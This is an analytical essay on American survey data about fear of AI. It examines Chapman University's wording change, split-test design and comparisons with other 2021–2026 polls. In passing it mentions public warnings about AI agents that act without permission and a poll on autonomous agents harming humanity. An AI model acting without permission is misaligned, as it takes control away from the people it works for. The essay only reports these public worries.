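The 2015 ranking fits this explanation well. Far more people feared cyberterrorism and data tracking, which threaten systems that almost everyone relies on, than feared robots and AI, which few people then needed. The explanation also applies outside technology, to the fear of government corruption, since citizens depend on officials and have little control over whether they are corrupt.

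Fear of technology people don't understand has always been the least common of the technology fears, though it should rank high if dependence on mysterious machines causes fear. Perhaps people are comfortable with technology they don't understand as long as it works, and become afraid only when they can imagine someone using it against them.

The gap between users and non-users also fits the explanation poorly. Weekly users probably depend on AI more than people who never use it, yet fewer of them fear its effect on politics. The explanation could be made to fit by adding that users at least control their own use, while non-users live with the consequences of other people's. But it would then fit equally well if users had turned out to be more afraid, so the gap cannot count as evidence for it.

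Only 21.9% of respondents feared death, about half as many as feared corporate tracking of personal data. Commenting on this odd result, Bader added that a fear rating combines how horrible people think something would be with how likely they think it is. This could also explain the 2026 gap, as frequent users may consider damage to politics just as serious but less likely.

Chapman could test the dependence explanation by asking respondents how much they rely on AI and how much control they feel they have over it. If the explanation is right, fear should be most common among people who report high reliance and little control.

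### Fear and the news

The researchers also attribute fears to news coverage. In Chapman University's 2017 press release, Bader saw signs that people "tend to fear what they are exposed to in the media". The release connects fear about drinking water, for instance, with reports of lead poisoning in Flint, Michigan. The researchers applied the same idea when they linked the Paris agreement to climate fears and Iran to fear of a world war.

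In 2017, about 60% of respondents were afraid that Islamic extremists threatened national security, and 51% said the same of white supremacists. Only about a third named militias or left-wing revolutionaries, and a fifth named extreme environmentalists. Ed Day, who chaired Chapman's sociology department, said Americans were generally more afraid of groups discussed in the media, although "the trend isn't perfect".

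The researchers matched fears to news stories after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. The release gives no count of stories about each subject, and a team looking for a news story behind a common fear will nearly always find one. Environmental fears rose in 2017, but the wording of the question also changed that year.

The fear of corrupt officials is hard to explain by news coverage alone. In 2015 Bader thought it made sense for this fear to top the list in the middle of a presidential campaign. It has topped the list in every wave since, with or without a campaign. News may explain some of its movement from year to year, but an election cannot explain why it has ranked first for 11 waves.

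The timing of the rise in fear is consistent with an effect of media coverage of AI. Fear of computers replacing workers rose in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, while several other fears fell. The survey item did not yet mention AI. Millions of people had read about chatbots by then, but many had also tried one, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the product.

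In the 2015 data, people who watched more science fiction, fantasy and superhero stories were slightly more afraid of robots and AI, with a correlation of 0.06. Adding viewing habits to the demographic traits explained a further 0.4% of the variation in fear, so watching such fiction evidently had little to do with who was afraid. This test did not cover news.

Discover's *There's More to Technophobia Than the Fear of Technology* describes a related idea, that phones and computers spread fear by giving people constant access to information about threats, including unlikely ones. If so, people who follow the news closely should be more afraid of AI than people who don't. Chapman's questionnaire covers news habits, so researchers could check this with existing data. A link would not show whether news makes people afraid or frightened people seek out news.

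A stricter test would be to count stories about AI and jobs, AI and elections, and AI and the economy in the weeks before each wave, then use the counts to predict which AI fears will rise, before anyone sees the answers. Chapman could first do this in 2027, when it will have an earlier year's answers to the new AI questions for comparison.

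## What experiments show about question wording and order

The share of respondents who reported fear on Chapman's job-replacement item rose by 15.2 percentage points in 2024, when the item's wording changed from "computers" to "AI". The survey alone cannot show how much of that rise came from the new word.

A split test can isolate the effect of a single word. Researchers randomly split one sample in half and ask both halves the same questions at the same time, changing only that word. Random assignment spreads anxious people, Democrats and retirees about evenly across the halves, and both halves answer after the same news events. A difference in answers too large to be chance must therefore come from the word.

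For shares near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two equal halves is

1.96 × √(*D* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of respondents in both halves together and *D* is the design effect. With the 1,008 respondents and design effect of 1.69 from 2024, the margin would have been ±8.0 points. Such a test would probably have detected a wording effect of 15 points, but it could easily have missed one of 5.

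### The name of the machine

The closest match to Chapman's wording change is *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer et al., 2022), which reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, on systems that make decisions about people. The descriptions differed only in the system's name. Some names changed how people saw the systems, but "computer program" and "AI" gave similar results. Their ratings on a 7-point scale differed by 0.15 for fairness and 0.19 for trust, and both differences could be due to chance.

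A change of 0.19 on a 7-point scale is roughly equivalent to 0.095 on Chapman's scale, which has three steps instead of six. The average would change by that much if 9.5 people in 100 moved up one step. The fear share rises only when someone moves from "slightly afraid" to "afraid". It would rise by about 3 percentage points if the moves were spread evenly over the three steps, and by 9.5 if all of them were at that one step. This gives only an idea of scale, because the 0.19 is for trust and fairness, not fear.

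The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* describes a 2018 split test that compared "AI" with "robots". In the survey, 2,000 US adults each saw one of three statements about technologies that "require careful management". The percentages are in the Centre's *Appendix B*.

| Technology in the statement | Respondents | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 667 | 84.4% |
| Robots | 677 | 82.0% |
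| AI and robots | 656 | 81.5% |

The largest gap between versions is 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. But more than 80% agreed with every version, so a more alarming word could not have raised the figure much. People can also want something managed carefully without being afraid of it.

*Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, measured anxiety in 552 participants, which neither of the other experiments did. Participants viewed "computers" more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies". This supports the idea that Chapman's switch from "robots" to "computers" in 2016 lowered the share of respondents who reported fear on the job item, although fears whose wording had not changed fell just as far that year.

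A word can also change what people think the question is about. In another part of the 2018 survey, each group of about 500 people saw one term ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and chose which of ten technologies used it. Only 40% of the "AI" group chose industrial robots, compared with 65% of the "automation" group. For Google Search, the figures were 36% and 52%. These gaps are far larger than any of the differences in attitude, and they suggest that two people who give the same answer may have different technologies in mind.

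What people picture when they hear "AI" has also changed. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months, and the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34%. Wording effects from 2018 or 2022 may therefore be out of date. Chapman's items don't define the term, which can also matter. In an experiment with different definitions of AI, 21% of participants said their understanding had changed (FrameWorks Institute, *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

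Newer experiments have kept AI as the subject and varied the language used to describe it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about AI systems to read. Half of the versions described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and half avoided such terms. The wording had little or no effect on almost all outcomes, including views on whether AI would replace human workers.

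Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and came away with a more negative view of its effect on society, but their answers about replacing workers hardly changed. The data on replacing workers were seven times as likely if the articles had no effect as if they had one. If several pages of warnings did not change these answers, it seems unlikely that one word would change them much. But the questions asked what AI would be able to do and whether people would prefer it, for example as a doctor or teacher. People can become more afraid of a future without changing what they expect to happen.

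### The kind of harm

The 2026 items on politics and the economy name what AI might damage. The 2018 survey reported by the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that people think specific harms are more likely than harm in general. Respondents put the chance of "harmful consequences of AI" within ten years at 45% on average. For 13 more specific problems, the Centre's *Appendix C* lists averages from 55% to 69%, including 62% for technological unemployment and 69% for digital manipulation.

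The gap of 10 to 24 points can't be attributed to wording alone, because the general question set a much higher threshold for harm. It defined a global risk as one that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population, while the specific questions asked about effects on large numbers of people in the United States. A fair test would use the same threshold in every question and vary only the type of harm.

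Answers also depend on whether a question is about society or the person answering. The Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?* uses Pew data in which nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers generally, but only one in three about its effect on themselves. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found a similar split in the United States and Germany. A majority saw "digital technologies and automation" as a major threat to employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects.

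The first version of their paper dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT and a few months after 27.6% of Chapman's respondents feared computers replacing workers. Many people thus worried about automation without any prompt about AI. "Computers" may simply have been a poor word for capturing that worry. If so, the switch to "AI" in 2024 brought existing concern into the figures. (Seeing a threat is not the same as being afraid of it, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.)

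Press reports give the subjects of some of the new AI items, and all of these, except perhaps personal relationships, direct attention to society. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and then what they had been thinking about. Of those who had thought only of effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% of those who had considered society.

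The 31-point gap in agreement probably overstates the effect that rewording the question could have. Respondents chose what to think about, and people who already dislike AI may be quicker to think of lost jobs or election interference. Randomly assigning respondents to a question about personal effects or one about social effects would remove this problem.

Chapman's question also mentions only fear, while some polls offer a positive answer too. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% of adults were equally concerned and excited about AI. People in that group could truthfully tell Chapman that they were afraid. No experiment identified here splits a sample between a fear-only question about AI and a balanced one, so the size of this effect is unknown. The fear-only wording could raise the 51.9% figure for AI harming politics, but it cannot explain changes in the job item,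 because Chapman has asked only about fear in every wave since 2015.

### Position and mode

No experiment identified here tests how a group of AI items affects the fear ratings within it. One alarming item could make the next seem either worse or less alarming. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) randomly assigned a probability sample of 3,861 people to see a news article with or without a label saying it was AI-made. The label made the article seem less accurate, but the effect was weaker when the researchers drew more attention to the use of AI. The label did not make people more concerned about online misinformation in general.

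The 2018 survey avoided a fixed context by showing each respondent five global risks drawn at random from 15, one at a time. Chapman shows the technology items together in a block but shuffles their order, which creates a small experiment on order. If all five AI items in 2026 were in that block, about 244 of the 1,221 respondents rated the jobs item before any other AI item, and about 977 rated it after at least one. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the context effect, with a margin of error of about ±8 points if the weights varied as much as in 2025.

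Researchers can measure an order effect only if the data file records the order each person saw. The Pew Research Center (2025) questionnaire includes an instruction to record this order where it reverses the answer choices for a question on AI's future impact. It also has separate web and telephone wordings. For example, web respondents see "Not sure" on the screen, while interviewers read the choices aloud to telephone respondents.

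Such differences could affect answers on a fear scale, but no experiment identified here compares web and telephone answers on Chapman's fear scale. The survey mode is unlikely to have caused the rise, since SSRS used the web in both 2022 and 2024. Mode matters more when comparing Chapman's results with those of telephone polls.

### Could the new word explain 19 points?

The table lists the changes in Chapman's survey alongside the closest evidence. The Langer figures use the conversion above. Some experiments match the survey much more closely than others.

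| Change in Chapman's survey | Change in fear share | Nearest evidence | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job item, "robots" (2015) to "computers" (2016) | −12.3 | Ragot and colleagues | computers seen more favourably |
| Job item, "computers" (2022) to "AI" (2024) | +19.2 | Langer and colleagues | about 3 points, at most 9.5 |
| Same change | +19.2 | "AI" against "robots", 2018 | at most 2.9 points |
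| "Artificial intelligence" (2015) to AI harming politics (2026) | +29.7 | general against specific harms, 2018 | 10 to 24 points, with other differences |
| One AI item (2025) to five (2026) | job item down at least 1.9 | none | unknown |

No measured effect of changing the machine's name is close to 19 points. To cause a rise that large alone, the word "AI" would have had to raise the average on Chapman's scale by at least 0.19, equivalent to 0.38 on a 7-point scale, which is twice the larger difference in the Langer experiments. If the effect were about 3 points, changes in opinion and chance would account for the other 16 or so.

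A Pew Research Center poll that also changed its wording points in the same direction. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited. A year later it asked only about "artificial intelligence (AI)", and the figure was 38%. This was not a split test, so a real change in opinion could have hidden a wording effect. Both versions also contained the words "artificial intelligence", which Chapman's "computers" item did not.

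The main weakness of all this evidence is that none of the experiments compared how afraid people were of "computers" replacing workers with how afraid they were of "AI" doing so. Dreksler, Law and colleagues found in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025) that the vast majority of survey questions on AI measure what people think rather than what they feel. Changing a word may affect fear more than it affects trust or support for regulation. The comparison with other fears in 2023 and 2024 allowed for a wording effect of about 9 points, and the experiments do not rule out an effect of that size, but they make it unlikely that the new word caused the whole rise.

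### A test of "computers" against "AI"

Chapman could measure the effect of this wording in its next wave by asking a random half of the sample to rate "computers replacing people in the workforce" and the other half to rate "artificial intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce". Both halves would need to answer before they saw any other AI item. Otherwise people in the "computers" half would already have AI in mind, and the test would understate the difference.

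With 1,221 respondents and the 2025 design effect of 1.35, the margin of error would be ±6.5 points. The survey would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a true effect of 9 points. Detecting a 3-point effect with the same probability would take about 11,000 interviews. A null result from one wave would therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

A third version of the question using "new technology" would show whether "AI" sounds frightening or "computers" sounds harmless. Dividing the sample into three would widen the margin of error to about ±8 points, so the two-way test should come first.

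A test in 2027 would measure only that year's wording effect, and both words may mean something different by then from what they meant in 2024. It would still be useful for the series, because the "computers" half would extend the record that stopped in 2023 and the "AI" half would continue the one that began in 2024. If the "computers" figure were still close to 31.6% while the "AI" figure was near 49%, most of the apparent rise would probably be due to the change in wording. If both were near 49%, Americans would have become much more afraid of machines taking jobs under either wording.

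## What other American polls show about AI

Chapman changed its job-replacement item in 2024 and added four AI items in 2026, so its figures can't show how far opinion moved. Several other pollsters have asked Americans AI questions more than once without changing the wording. Their results show a large rise in concern in 2023 and, on some questions, another between 2025 and 2026.

### The jump in 2023

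Pew Research Center has the longest series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
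| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 adults from its probability panel in 2026, with a margin of error of ±1.8 points, and 5,023 in 2025, according to its *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

Almost all of the rise in concern came in the seven and a half months between December 2022 and early August 2023. Pew had changed its question after 2021 but used the same wording on both of those dates, so the change can't explain the 14-point rise between them. The December 2022 interviews began less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and concern was then about the same as a year earlier. Since August 2023 the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be chance.

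Most of the increase in Pew's poll came from the group with mixed feelings, which shrank by 10 points, while the excited group shrank by 5. Someone with mixed feelings in 2022 could already have told Chapman that they were afraid of AI, so a question about fear alone might have shown a smaller increase.

Chapman's job-replacement item followed a similar path, rising by 19.2 points between April 2022 and March 2024 and barely moving in 2025. Pew's jump falls entirely between those first two dates, which supports the view that Americans did become more worried and that the word "AI" did not create the whole rise. But Pew's series doesn't show how much of Chapman's rise came before its 2023 survey and how much came after. If Chapman's 2023 interviews took place in spring, as usual, Pew's jump could have come before them, after them, or partly before and partly after.

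A series on jobs gives some support to the opposite view. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey with Bentley University, 75% of adults in 2023 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, and 73% did in 2025. Over the same two years, Chapman's figure rose from 31.6% to 49.2%. If Americans had become much more worried about AI and jobs after the spring of 2023, Gallup's figure would probably have risen too. It did not, which suggests that the new word added something to Chapman's figure. The evidence is weak, though, because Gallup asks what people expect, not what they fear, and a figure of 75% has limited room to rise.

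### A second rise from 2025 to 2026

Pew's main series was flat after 2023, but answers to other questions changed. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated questions that it had last published in April 2025. The table shows its results alongside those from the other repeated questions.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | — | 31% | 39% |
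| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | — | — | 44% | 55% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs within 20 years (Pew Research Center) | — | 64% | — | 71% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs within 10 years (Gallup) | 75% | — | 73% | 79% |
| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | — | — | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete, employed adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% | — | 21% | 30% |

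Every question asked in both 2025 and 2026 shows an increase. Gallup's figure for harm rose sharply between those years, but only to about its 2023 level, because views of AI had improved from 2023 to 2025.

Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in expected harm also looks less dramatic when broken down, because the share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%. The rest of the change came from people without an opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%. Some Americans may have been forming an opinion about AI for the first time.

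Pew's question could have missed this kind of rise. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 could not give a stronger answer in 2026, even if their worry had grown. But the same person might well have moved from expecting equal harm and good to expecting more harm than good.

Young adults changed most in Gallup's survey. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who saw AI as doing more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of them have been.

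In June 2025, Pew found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later the figures were 56% and 49%, so the small rise in Pew's national figure came from Democrats.

The rise in worry about jobs is hard to reconcile with Chapman's 2026 results. Quinnipiac's interviews took place within weeks of Chapman's in both years. Between those years, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points, while the share who told Chapman they feared AI replacing workers fell by at least 1.9 points. People can expect job losses without fearing them, which may explain part of the difference. But the share of workers concerned about their own jobs also rose, by 9 points, and that question comes much closer to measuring fear.

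Another possible explanation is that Chapman's 2026 sample was less fearful in general, since most of the other common fears on its list fell too. If so, fear on the job item could have fallen even though worry about AI and work was growing, and the first results for the new AI items would have been higher with a sample like the one from 2025.

### Little change during 2026

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed the same panel before and after Chapman's April interviews, from 17 February to 20 March and from 16 June to 19 July. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results for 1,330 adults in the earlier wave and 1,320 in the later one, which had a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The main question was about the impact of AI on the United States over the next ten years. The share who expected a negative impact went from 41.9% to 39.5%.

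That fall of 2.4 points could be chance, since its 95% range runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both waves, the average fall was 1.4 points, which could also be chance. Individual answers were less steady than the totals, with a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers in the two waves.

The share of people opposed to new data centers in their area changed far more, rising from 48.9% in the earlier wave to 60.6% in the later one. This fits Marketplace's point that local opposition hardened after Chapman's interviews. It also shows that people can turn against one part of the AI industry within four months without changing their view of AI as a whole.

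As in Chapman's survey, people who used AI were less negative about it, but the gap was much wider. In the summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. In Chapman's survey, the gap between people who never used AI and weekly users was 9 points, but that question covered only harm to politics.

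Quinnipiac repeated its daily-life question in September, after a summer of warnings about AI agents that act without permission. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, describes rising concern and reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Both polls could be right, because people can become more worried about where AI is heading without expecting more harm from it in daily life.

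### Polls with a single reading

Two of the most widely reported results of autumn 2026 have no earlier figures for comparison. One is about the pace of AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said the pace was about right and 8% too slow.

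Other pollsters asked similar questions earlier in the year. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports 6 in 10 registered voters in January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February. YouGov (2026), whose panel anyone can join, found 71% in early May.

Putting these four figures in order would suggest a rise in spring and a fall by autumn, but the questions and samples differ too much for that. Pew, for example, offered "not sure", and 16% took it. Without them, the share who said "too quickly" would be

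63 / (100 − 16) = 75%,

well above AP-NORC's 64%. All four polls found a majority who think AI is moving too fast, and none of them can show whether that majority grew.

Quinnipiac's September poll found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The release gives no earlier figure for this question. "Somewhat concerned" may be closer to Chapman's "slightly afraid" than to its "afraid", and Chapman's fear shares don't include people who are "slightly afraid".

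Two other polls from the same weeks support a cautious reading. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In an October poll that Ipsos conducted for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction. The results range from 33% to 73%, but they agree fairly well after allowing for the strength of the answers. About a third of Americans are seriously worried about extinction, and about as many again are worried to some degree. "Terrified" describes at most the first group, and "now" implies a change that a single poll can't show.

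### How much wording changes the balance

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys. Roser used only surveys with random samples, because polls that anyone can join are sometimes very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked its own panel the same question.

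The most recent of the five polls, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, had 2,545 respondents on 9–13 October and a margin of error of ±2 points (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026)). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents call AI bad for society and 42% call it good.

The last column of the table counts only people who gave a negative or positive answer.

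| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Negative, of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June: concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 37% | 85% |
| Gallup, May: harm or good | 39% | 9% | 52% | 81% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July: impact on the US | 39% | 18% | 35% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March: harm or good in daily life | 55% | 34% | not offered | 62% |
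| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October: bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | not offered | 58% |

More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, as Roser stresses, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The negative share ranges from 39% to 57%, while the positive share ranges much more widely, from 9% to 42%. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but by less than three to two in the October poll.

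Pew's middle answer probably accounts for much of this difference. If Pew and Ipsos measured the same attitude, and opinion did not change between June and October, removing the middle answer would have added about 5 points to the negative side and 33 to the positive side. That would mean most people with mixed feelings lean towards AI when a poll makes them choose. But the questions differ in other ways, since a person can be concerned about something and still think it is good for society.

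Roser also notes that Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people was about two to one in 2021 and is now more than five to one. The ratio exaggerates the change. Concern rose from 37% to 52%, while excitement fell from 18% to 9%, and that drop alone doubled the ratio. If excitement had stayed at 18%, the ratio in 2026 would have been 2.9 to one.

Chapman's results don't show how Americans weigh positive against negative views of AI, because its question offers no positive answer. The 51.9% who feared AI harming the political process is close to Pew's latest figure of 52% for concern about AI, but the similarity is a coincidence.

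### Which harms people name

Politics came first among Chapman's AI items, followed by the economy. Other polls had different harms at the top, partly because their lists differed. The table shows the five AI harms in Chapman's survey, five risks from ABC News' account of the October poll, and the five areas where the most respondents in Annenberg's summer wave expected a negative impact.

| Chapman, April: afraid | Ipsos, October: high risk | Annenberg, June–July: negative impact |
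|---|---|---|
| Political process, 51.9% | AI hacking secure computers, 73% | Personal privacy and data security, 69% |
| Economy, 49.7% | Loss of many jobs, 65% | Children's safety online, 61% |
| Environment, at most 47.3% | People unable to decide without AI, 62% | Employment and jobs, 58% |
| Jobs, at most 47.3% | More economic inequality, 54% | Accuracy of online news and information, 51% |
| Personal relationships, at most 47.3% | Human extinction, 33% | Environment, 48% |

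Chapman's five AI items left out hacking and privacy, the most common worries in the other two polls. The survey has long had items on cyberterrorism and data tracking, but these don't mention AI. An item on AI breaking into computer systems might have ranked above the one on politics, and headlines about the 2026 results would then have focused on hacking.

The other polls also reverse Chapman's order for jobs and the economy. In Annenberg's survey, 58% expected AI to be bad for jobs, while 38% had expected it to be bad for the economy when the center asked in February and March. The form of the questions may explain the difference. Annenberg's respondents could weigh growth against lost jobs and answer that AI would be good for the economy. Chapman asked only how afraid people were of AI hurting the economy, and even people who expect growth can fear that. Respondents may also find a damaged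 economy more frightening than lost jobs, even if they think it is less likely.

None of the Ipsos or Annenberg risks in the table is about elections. The closest is the accuracy of online news and information, which ranked below privacy, children's safety and jobs in Annenberg's survey. This is some reason to doubt that politics is the AI harm Americans worry about most, although AI could also affect politics in ways other than spreading false information.

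Polls suggest that Americans worry more about what people do with technology than about losing control of machines. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Chapman's 2015 results had a similar pattern, with far more fear of hackers and data collection than of robots. Still, 33% is a large minority, and Chapman's known AI items don't cover the danger of autonomous agents harming humanity.

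### Fear and political priority

The percentage of people who say they fear something doesn't show whether they think about it when no survey brings it up, or whether it affects their vote. Gallup comes closer to measuring this by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories.

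Hardly anyone mentions AI when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In July 2026 Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, and under 0.5% named a problem in the category "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). In September the category reached 1%, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. By comparison, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

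Some respondents who named jobs or democracy may have been thinking of AI, but counting all of them would bring the total to only about 5%, since 1% named jobs in September and 3% named elections or democracy. Respondents could also name more than one problem, and many did, as the answers add up to 133%.

The same gap appears for other fears on Chapman's list. In 2026, 47.3% of its respondents feared a terrorist attack, but only 1% of respondents in Gallup's September survey named terrorism as the most important problem. An attack would be terrible, but most people don't see terrorism as the country's main problem day to day. They may see AI the same way. Government is the exception because it comes first in both surveys, as corrupt officials in Chapman's and as poor leadership in Gallup's.

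Support for regulating AI is also a poor measure of how much priority people give it. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. These questions don't measure what people would give up for government action on AI, or whether it matters more to them than prices or immigration.

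Support for a pause also depends on how the choices are worded. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted development to slow down. Many people who agree with a pause may prefer something milder when a poll offers it.

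Data centers are the clearest case of AI becoming a political issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers have been prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. A voter who opposes one nearby may be thinking about electricity bills, water or noise, and may not name AI as the country's main problem.

Voters who care most about AI have no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither.
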